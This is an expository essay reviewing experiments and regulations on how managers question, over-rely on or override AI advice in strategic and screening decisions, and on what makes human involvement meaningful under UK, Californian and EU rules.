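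Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 global health proposals should go on to the next round. They judged some proposals alone, some with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with both a recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators who saw AI recommendations were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

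An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, compares factual criteria with criteria that call for personal judgement. Whether the AI gave a rationale made no difference on factual criteria. On matters of judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave one, and experts did so as much as non-experts. This is worrying for strategy because its value assumptions are matters of judgement. Lane and colleagues also point out that a language model generates its rationale the same way it generates its recommendation, from patterns in its training text. A fluent rationale is therefore not a record of how the model reached its answer.

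Both groups of evaluators with AI screened proposals better than people working alone. Adding a rationale did not improve the screening further, and Lane and colleagues found some evidence that it led evaluators to reject more proposals that were unconventional but had high potential. A company that used AI in the same way to filter strategic options might therefore make better choices on average but lose its most original ideas. The experiment is closer to strategy than most, because the proposals had no known right answer. But it covered only a first round of screening, in which the organiser loses one proposal among many if a rejection is mistaken, whereas a company may have only one chance to get a merger right.

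In the mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's reasons for failing a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to overrule the AI. Looking more closely at the reasons may have made them sceptical, or they may have already disagreed and clicked more to find support for their view.

A manager often knows something the AI does not, such as that a plant's best engineers would refuse to move. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge when they can read the AI's reasoning. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. A formula determined the correct answers from each candidate's education, experience and personality, and gave personality the most weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended whether to hire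 each candidate without access to the personality score. Participants didn't see the score either in the first 20 rounds. In the next 20 they did, and the researchers told them the AI lacked it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI when neither saw personality | Agreement with AI when only the participant saw it | Gain in accuracy from seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
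| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Participants in every group relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, and their decisions improved. Those who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their decisions improved less. This happened even though they had to decide on their own before seeing the AI's advice, which should have made them less dependent on it. The effect was modest, about four percentage points of agreement with the AI, and a short explanation was as persuasive as a long one.

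To make the model's original reasoning readable, Chen and colleagues also had a language model condense it into reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief version, they ruled out phrases like "difficult to decide". The experiment therefore doesn't show how people react to reasoning that includes expressions of uncertainty. But an analyst who turns AI output into a board paper may well remove these in the same way.

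A third experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond hiring and health proposals. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy did not change significantly. This happened even though participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

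### Preferring not to know

Managers may also avoid an explanation of the AI's advice because they suspect they won't like it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but when an explanation was also available, only about 45% wanted to see it.

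Participants who earned more if the borrower repaid the loan were keener to see the prediction than those whose pay did not depend on repayment. They were also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew that it could involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it. This difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Participants apparently wanted to avoid learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory, and did not mind reading explanations in general.

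Executives can face the same temptation. Suppose a chief executive will earn a bonus if a restructuring saves enough money, and the AI recommends closing the site with the oldest workforce. If the chief executive asks why the AI chose that site, the answer may be that older workers cost more, which would make the closure harder to defend. By not asking, the chief executive can keep the savings and still say honestly that nobody intended to target older staff. But executives have less room to avoid the question than Chan's participants did, because a union or a journalist can ask it.

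People can also leave AI advice unquestioned because they don't realise how useful an explanation would be. In another of Chan's experiments, an AI system labelled a loan as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap would be unreliable. Yet they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. People offered more, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the logic.

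A regional manager at the bank in the previous section remembers that branch A cut its opening hours two years ago. Because the shorter hours could explain low visitor numbers, the manager has more reason to ask whether those numbers drove the recommendation. Chan's result suggests that the manager may instead feel well informed already and not ask.

### Time pressure and blame

Experiments provide only weak evidence that lack of time leads people to accept AI advice without questioning it. Brian Elliott, who co-led the Charter survey, told Peck that executives are under pressure to know the answers to many questions very quickly, and that AI lets them look smart fast. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, however, participants given only 30 seconds for each puzzle solved fewer puzzles but did not consult the chatbot more often. They followed its wrong answers about as often as people with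 unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%). In the startup experiment described in the previous section, *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, time limits also had no significant effect on how well people predicted outcomes.

Time pressure in a company may work differently, though. Thirty seconds is enough to notice that the ball cannot cost 10 cents, but directors who receive a 300-page pack the evening before a vote cannot trace where a weight came from, however sceptical they are. In that case they accept the advice because the deadline leaves them no time to check it, which neither experiment tested.

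Incentives may matter more than time. Suppose a recommendation has probability p of being wrong, a check would find the error with probability d, and the error would cost L. Ignoring everything else, checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > cost of checking

Suppose an AI system recommends a closure that would cost the company £10 million if it were a mistake. If there is a 10% chance that the advice is wrong and a 30% chance that a check would catch the mistake, the check is worth £300,000 to the company. But the manager who decides whether to check may care more about the loss to their own pay and career. If they expect to lose only £20,000 because they can point to the system, the check is worth £600 to them, which hardly justifies working through a weekend. The figures are invented, but they show how a manager can have good reasons to accept advice that the company would want them to question.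 In strategy, the chance of catching a mistake may also be low, since there are few past cases to test the advice against.

There is little direct evidence that managers rely on AI so that they can blame it. Work AI Institute's *The Work AI Index* (2026), based on a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, reports that 28% blame their own mistakes on AI. However, the survey covers ordinary work rather than strategic decisions, and it does not show that people expected to blame AI when they accepted its advice. Elliott interprets the Charter survey differently. He told Batchelder that executives use output they doubt because they are less afraid that a mistake will cost them their job. If he is right, executives may not need to blame the system, since their position already protects them. Under either explanation, L is small for the person who decides.

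In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people questioned AI more when they had a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, but still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Because the same participants received both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Companies can pay executives for good results, but they can't give them feedback this fast.

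### When managers reject AI advice instead

Managers can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgement. *Beyond Black Boxes* summarises experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues from 2015 and 2018, which found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even minor errors and return to human judgement that is worse. They are much more willing to use the algorithm if they can adjust its output slightly. Aversion can do as much harm as over-reliance. At MIT Solve, for instance, evaluators did worst when they had no AI.

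Whether people trust or reject AI advice seems to depend largely on what they can see of the system's errors. Keding and Meissner's executives read about an AI adviser in a scenario and trusted it, while aversion typically follows a visible mistake. But seeing mistakes does not always put people off. Shaw and Nave's rewarded participants repeatedly learned that the chatbot had misled them, yet accepted its correct answers slightly more often than the others did (92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%). This is probably because they could check each answer themselves, so they did not need to reject them all. Knowing about a specific gap in the system's information also helps, since people in the hiring experiment relied less on Gemini once they knew it had not seen the personality scores.

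Managers get few of these corrections when they make strategic decisions, so the errors they notice will often be small, such as an out-of-date headcount or a misnamed town. A board might reject a sound ranking because of a trivial error, or accept a badly chosen weight because all the other figures are accurate.

Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about freedom to adjust also raises a concern for companies that require a manager to approve every AI recommendation. Managers may be comfortable with the output because they can change it, whether or not they ever do and whether or not their changes would improve the decision.

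## Whether human questioning improves the decision

If an AI is usually right, a manager who overrides it may make the decision worse and harm the people they want to protect. A loan officer who overturns a refusal out of sympathy may leave the applicant with a debt they can't repay. A board that rejects advice to close a loss-making plant may save 200 jobs for a year and then lose 1,000 when the company fails. On this view, managers who care about stakeholders should want the most accurate decision, and should accept the system's recommendations if they are more accurate than their own.

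### When overrides help

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of them. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. If 40 of the overrides are right, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 60:

900 + 40 − 60 = 880

If an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations right and managers override 100 of them, the effect on accuracy depends on how many overrides are right. If 40 are right, the overrides correct 40 errors and introduce 60, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If 60 are right, they correct 60 errors and introduce 40, so accuracy rises to 92%. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only when more than half of them are right.

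Improving an AI's decisions by questioning them is hard when its errors are rare. If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, a reviewer who overrides 100 at random would correct about 10 errors and spoil about 90 right answers, cutting accuracy to 82%. To break even, the reviewer has to override 50 of the 100 errors and only 50 of the 900 right answers, which means being nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Reviewers have to be more selective as AI systems improve. If the AI gets 990 decisions right, the required ratio rises to 99, and a reviewer who overrides 100 decisions lowers accuracy even if they catch every error, because they correct 10 mistakes and introduce 90.

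The threshold of one half assumes that all mistakes cost the same. Suppose that wrongly closing a plant costs £10 million, while wrongly keeping it open costs £2 million because the company can still close it next year. If q is the probability that the manager is right to block a recommended closure, blocking it pays on average when

q × 10 > (1 − q) × 2

which means q > 1/6. A manager can therefore be right to block a closure that is probably correct. Strategic decisions are hard to reverse, so this matters more for them than for most decisions. But it only favours caution about irreversible steps. The same reasoning makes it riskier to override an AI system that advises against one.

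### Decisions without a right answer

To count right and wrong overrides, somebody has to find out afterwards which were which. In strategy this is often impossible.

One reason is that people may disagree about values, such as the weight on profit in the branch example. When they do, no later evidence can show that an override was an error. One can still ask whether the manager understood what the override would do and had the authority to make it, but neither question is about accuracy.

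The other reason is that companies make few strategic decisions and never see what would have happened had they chosen differently. Even if a company could tell which of its overrides were right, a handful would not reliably show whether its managers are usually right to override. Managers who are right in 60% of their overrides will get at least three out of five right about 68% of the time, but those who are right in only 40% will still do so about 32% of the time.

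Many strategic decisions also contain factual questions, such as how many customers will leave after a closure, and the arithmetic applies to those in principle. But an override can be right about the values while being wrong about the facts.

### Overseeing a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that involved such a conflict. The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. The participants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version left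 out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. They often disagreed with both, and even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the AI still influenced their choices. They favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. A warning and a willingness to disagree with the AI therefore did not prevent discrimination.

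The generic AI was also more accurate. It was right in about 92% of loan cases and 91% of job cases, while the fair version was right in about 85% of each. The researchers did not test the models on separate data, so these figures may be too high. Still, a professional who overrode the generic AI to treat women equally would probably have made less accurate predictions. Judged by accuracy alone, that override is a mistake, although preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons for human oversight. Most participants would also have earned more by always following either AI than they did using their own judgement.

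Beforehand, participants rated interviews, income and education as the most important characteristics and gender as the least. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put their employer first. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and soft qualities such as interview performance. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

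The interviews suggest a problem that also applies to strategic decisions, although choosing between two applicants is a very different task. Managers who question a closure may check whether it serves the company but never ask whether the company's priorities are fair to the town. Their questioning could then improve the forecast without changing how much weight the town's interests receive. In a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend guidelines on when to override the AI, a way for users to justify overrides, and monitoring of the outcomes that people and AI produce together. The experiment did not test these measures.

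### Adjustments that reduce accuracy

Even when a right answer exists, people can make an AI's output worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. For each group of five students, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and participants knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to submit the estimates unchanged, and others could adjust them.

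Participants who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by seven percentage points, and confidence in the predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. But participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did. This supports the earlier concern that letting people adjust an algorithm's output reassures them without improving the output.

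The participants may have missed the largest errors because they had no information that the model lacked, so a misleading student profile would have distorted both their judgement and the model's output. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, people saw a personality score that the AI did not have, and their decisions improved. Sele and Chugunova write on the Oxford Law Blogs that the effect of human review probably depends on the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can make sense of the information behind the recommendation. A plant manager who knows that a key customer is about to leave may therefore improve an AI's ranking of sites, while a director who has only the figures given to the AI may not.

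### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before language models were common in research. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

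The average conceals a sharp division. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from the same earlier study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
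| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong about it. If so, managers are least able to correct an AI on the subjects they know least about, which are also the subjects where they have most reason to use one.

Newer models have not changed the overall result. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. In tasks that involved choosing between options,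 AI alone now did significantly better than people alone. If the earlier pattern still holds, a person's involvement now improves accuracy in fewer decisions. The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably contains little evidence on the models that companies use in late 2026.

Both analyses set a demanding standard because they identify the better performer after the experiment, whereas a manager has to decide beforehand whether to rely on the AI. They also compare people using AI with people alone or AI alone, without separating those who question the AI from those who accept its answers. People using AI can fall short of the standard because they override good advice or because they follow bad advice and make mistakes they would have avoided alone.

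Some evidence also suggests that active questioning helps. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and users improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The researchers attribute this to a skill that includes drawing information out of the AI, checking for errors and relying on it to the right degree. The study is closer to how an executive can use a chatbot than the usual experiment, in which the AI gives one recommendation and the person accepts or rejects it. However, its questions had known answers.

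### AI and people on strategic tasks

Early research on strategy compared AI with experts' opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), a language model's evaluations of startup pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists, according to a later paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. The model judged somewhat like an investor, but both could have been wrong.

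In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) compared how accurately language models and people predicted outcomes that nobody knew yet. In the autumn of 2025, they took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models read anonymous 500-word summaries and predicted, for every possible pair, which project would raise more. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology.

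The researchers then compared each ranking with the money raised, using a correlation in which 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, the managers as a group 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor. Averaging their two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, better than the investor's alone but worse than Gemini's. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement as a final filter makes a good forecast worse.

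The warning is reasonable for this task, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The managers also did much better on a measure that may matter more to an investor. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, similar to the best models and well above the best investor's 50%. A company that defers to AI also has to choose which model to use, and nobody knew in advance that Gemini would come first. Claude models, which scored well on common benchmarks, came near the bottom of the AI ranking. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the strongest models again did well, but the two rankings of the models had a correlation of only about 0.54.

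The averaging also involved no questioning, since the investor never saw Gemini's reasons and could not point out anything it had missed. A Kickstarter forecast also covers only part of a strategic decision. The amount a project raises depends mainly on the public, whereas the result of a merger or a closure depends partly on what the company does next. The forecast also does not determine what the company's goals should be.

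In the startup experiment in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, people did talk to the AI. All of them had experience making business strategy decisions. They watched pitches for two startups, a water filter bottle that had succeeded and a charging device that had failed, listed the pros and cons of each, and chose the one they expected to do better. Some had three minutes for each startup, and some could ask GPT-4o for help. The table shows how many chose the successful startup.

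| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62.1% | 65.9% |
| Time limit | 54.3% | 64.8% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The apparent gain under time pressure may be real but too small for the experiment to confirm. Everyone judged the same two startups, so the result might differ for another pair.

The AI did broaden what people considered. Without a time limit, participants with AI covered an average of 9.4 topics in their lists, such as costs or market size, compared with 4.1 for those without it. Participants with AI also reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. A board that asks an AI system for every objection to a plan may likewise get a much longer list and no better idea of which objections matter.

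### Ways to make people question well

Questioning can make a decision better or worse, so it matters how people do it. Researchers have tested several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice.

A simple way to help people question AI advice can be to make them decide before they see it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In the first, an AI assessment was correct for two cases and wrong for the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement. The paper also describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again. People were most accurate when they made a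 forecast, saw the algorithm's assessment and then forecast again. They were less accurate if they saw the assessment first or never saw it.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes longer and doesn't always improve accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people who saw the advice first were quicker and over-relied on it more, but without time pressure they were about as accurate as those who saw it later. People who decide first presumably also reject more good advice, which offsets part of the benefit of less over-reliance.

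A board could use this technique by having directors write down which site they would close, and why, before they open the AI-drafted paper. This would work only if they had another source of information, because their first judgement is not independent of an AI system that has already chosen the options and summarised the evidence. Directors who have announced a view may also defend it out of pride, so it may be better to keep the notes private.

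People can also be more critical of advice if they have to consider why it might be wrong. Doctors and pilots use similar methods, such as checklists or a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier study in which this kind of requirement reduced over-reliance significantly compared with ordinary explanations. The most effective versions were often those that users found frustrating and cumbersome. This is a serious drawback in a company, because busy managers may fill in the required box with a standard phrase.

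Forcing techniques can fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that they have worked more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. It also notes that three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made excessive reliance on automation worse, and mentions fatigue among doctors who receive too many alerts.

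Companies can also appoint somebody to argue against the AI's recommendation, but there seems to be little direct experimental evidence on whether this improves AI-supported decisions. The Nvidia forecasts described in the previous section improved after managers talked to peers, who could object but had no duty to. The Aristotle system in *Beyond Black Boxes*, which also challenges its users to test their reasoning, helped experienced managers but not the average manager.

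The override arithmetic suggests that a challenger's objections help only if the board can tell the good ones from the bad, and reject the AI's advice in the right cases. Somebody who objects to every recommendation gives the board no information about which ones are wrong. Challenging a plan also takes the time of a person who understands it well enough to attack it, and a persuasive challenger may lead the board to abandon some good decisions. An AI challenger would save that person's time, but if it is the same model that made the recommendation, it may share the assumptions that need challenging.

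Making the assumptions easy to check and change may be more useful. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. In another study, users could better verify and correct an AI's data analysis when it was split into goals and assumptions they could edit. The bank could add a control that changes the weight on profit and immediately shows which branch would close. A director could then disagree with the weight without guessing whether the whole recommendation is wrong.

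This would also divide the work, with the AI estimating profits and customer numbers and the board deciding how much each should count. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause and effect. To establish that, an experiment would have to randomly assign teams to either divide the work or share it.

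Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had just started using the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. People may learn when to trust a system, but they may also stop checking it or start ignoring its warnings. A director who writes a careful page of objections before the first AI-drafted paper might write one line before the twentieth. Strategic decisions are rare, so this change could take years, but it may happen much sooner for directors who also read AI summaries at every ordinary meeting.

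## What makes human involvement meaningful

Human involvement in an AI-supported decision is meaningful if the person has the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the result, and uses them. It is nominal if the person approves the AI's output without examining it. A director's signature is not enough to show meaningful involvement, because it shows only that somebody approved the decision. Regulators have spelled out the difference because some of a company's legal duties depend on it, although their rules mostly concern decisions about individuals.

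### Six conditions

One way to work out the conditions is to imagine a badly wrong recommendation and ask what would have to be true for a person to stop it. Suppose the bank's software recommends closing branch A because it gets few visitors, but it gets few visitors only because the bank cut its opening hours. A director has to approve the closure.

The director first needs the competence to recognise the problem. A director who doesn't know that the software uses visits to measure local need could read about the shorter hours, have a week to think and the power to veto them, and still see nothing wrong.

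Directors need information as well as competence. A director who fully understands the scoring still can't find a fault in it if the board paper contains only the final scores, or if the supplier refuses to disclose the formula. Companies can easily provide one and neglect the other, since training doesn't reveal what a board paper omits, and directors without training may not be able to interpret a longer one.

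Reviewers also need enough time. The UK's data protection regulator gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending five minutes on each application would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. A board makes far fewer decisions, but late papers can leave its members just as short of time.

The director also needs authority, in practice as well as on paper. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's advice that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding an AI system. If the chief executive has promised the savings to investors and treats objections as disloyalty, the director may not dare to cast a dissenting vote.

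Human involvement must also come before the company commits itself. A director who discovers the error after the bank has given up the lease and dismissed the staff can do little about it. This condition is harder to apply to strategy than to a loan, because companies often commit themselves to a strategy gradually. By the time the board votes, the bank may have told investors about the savings and stopped recruiting at branch A, making it expensive to keep the branch open.

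Finally, the director has to use these powers, unlike the people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles they could have checked. Using the powers doesn't require disagreement, so a director who investigates the visitor numbers and then approves the closure has been meaningfully involved.

Doing fairly well on every condition may not be enough. If each of the six held independently in nine decisions out of ten, all six would hold in only 53%. The true figure would probably be higher because the conditions are not independent, since a director in a hurry is also less likely to ask questions. Meeting all six does not guarantee a good decision, because people often override correct AI advice.

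In a company, different people often meet different conditions. An analyst may have the competence, the information and the time, while only the board has the authority. Together they could stop the closure, but only if the analyst's doubts, unlike the caveats in Hill's example, reach the board before it votes.

### How the law states the conditions

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the organisation must tell that person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Act sets tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules date from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

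The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, proposed a fuller test in draft guidance published in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), a person should:

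- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Human involvement has to happen for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because designers do their work long before anybody applies it to a particular person.

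The guidance still seems to be a draft. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September. Its report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still refers to "forthcoming" guidance on automated decisions. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

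California's privacy regulator uses a three-part test for human involvement, in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any part is missing, the business counts as having replaced human decision-making, and it must meet extra duties when the decision concerns something like a person's job, loan or housing.

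Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

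| Condition | UK draft guidance | California | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Being able to understand the system and interpret its output |
| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Whatever is needed to interpret the output |
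| Time | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Authority | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | To disregard or reverse the output |
| Before commitment | Before the organisation applies the decision | Implied | While the system is in use |
| Actual use | In every decision | The reviewer must analyse the output | The overseer must be able to act |

None of the three lists enough time as a separate condition, though a reviewer needs time to analyse anything. The omission matters because a company can easily make review impossible by giving reviewers too little time, even if they keep all their powers.

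The other important difference is whether a person must examine the decision or only be able to. Article 14 is mostly about the ability to examine it, while the British and Californian tests require someone to do so. The UK Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision that an official could have examined but never did would pass that test but fail the one for ordinary organisations.

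A company might try to avoid such rules by having one organisation produce a score and another formally make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have had to explain the refusal, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not made the decision to refuse credit.

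The same reasoning can be applied to strategy, although the ruling does not address it. If a board nearly always closes the branch with the lower score, the person who chose the weight on profit decides, in practice, which branch closes.

UK law generally allows an organisation to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it offers the safeguards, so these laws don't support the claim that a decision is legitimate only if a person has examined it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, in which a person reviews an automated decision afterwards at the affected person's request. A refused applicant may get a fair result through intervention, but it works less well for a closure, since the bank may already have given up the building.

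### What the UK regulator found among employers

The best evidence on how often human involvement is only nominal comes from recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence between March 2025 and January 2026 from more than 30 employers that use automated hiring tools. These tools often score each applicant's suitability based on written answers, tests or games.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence indicating that employers were in practice using their tools to make solely automated decisions, although most believed the tools only supported decisions. These employers explained that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. But managers often seemed unlikely to look at the answers or scores of low-scoring applicants, and employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers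 from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

In the ICO's example, a tool labels applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every applicant and can open each one's answers. The manager reads the green applications and perhaps some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The manager is therefore meaningfully involved in some decisions made with the tool and not in others.

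When an AI system screens applicants and people interview only those who pass, no person assesses the rejected applicants, who have more reason to want it. Something similar could happen in strategy. If an AI system reduces 40 possible sites to a shortlist of five and the board spends a month on those, the board may be fully involved in choosing among the five, but nobody has examined why the system rejected the other 35.

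Employers who wrongly believed that a person was making the decisions also failed to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Applicants could therefore get neither a real human review before the decision nor the legal protections meant to make up for its absence. The ICO's *Key findings* also reports that many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which reduces the harm somewhat.

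The ICO's findings show that employers can sincerely misdescribe their own procedures. However, the employers took part voluntarily, and those with the most to hide may have stayed away. The ICO does not say how many employers failed its test. It also did not study outcomes, so the findings don't show that careful review would have led to better or fairer hiring.

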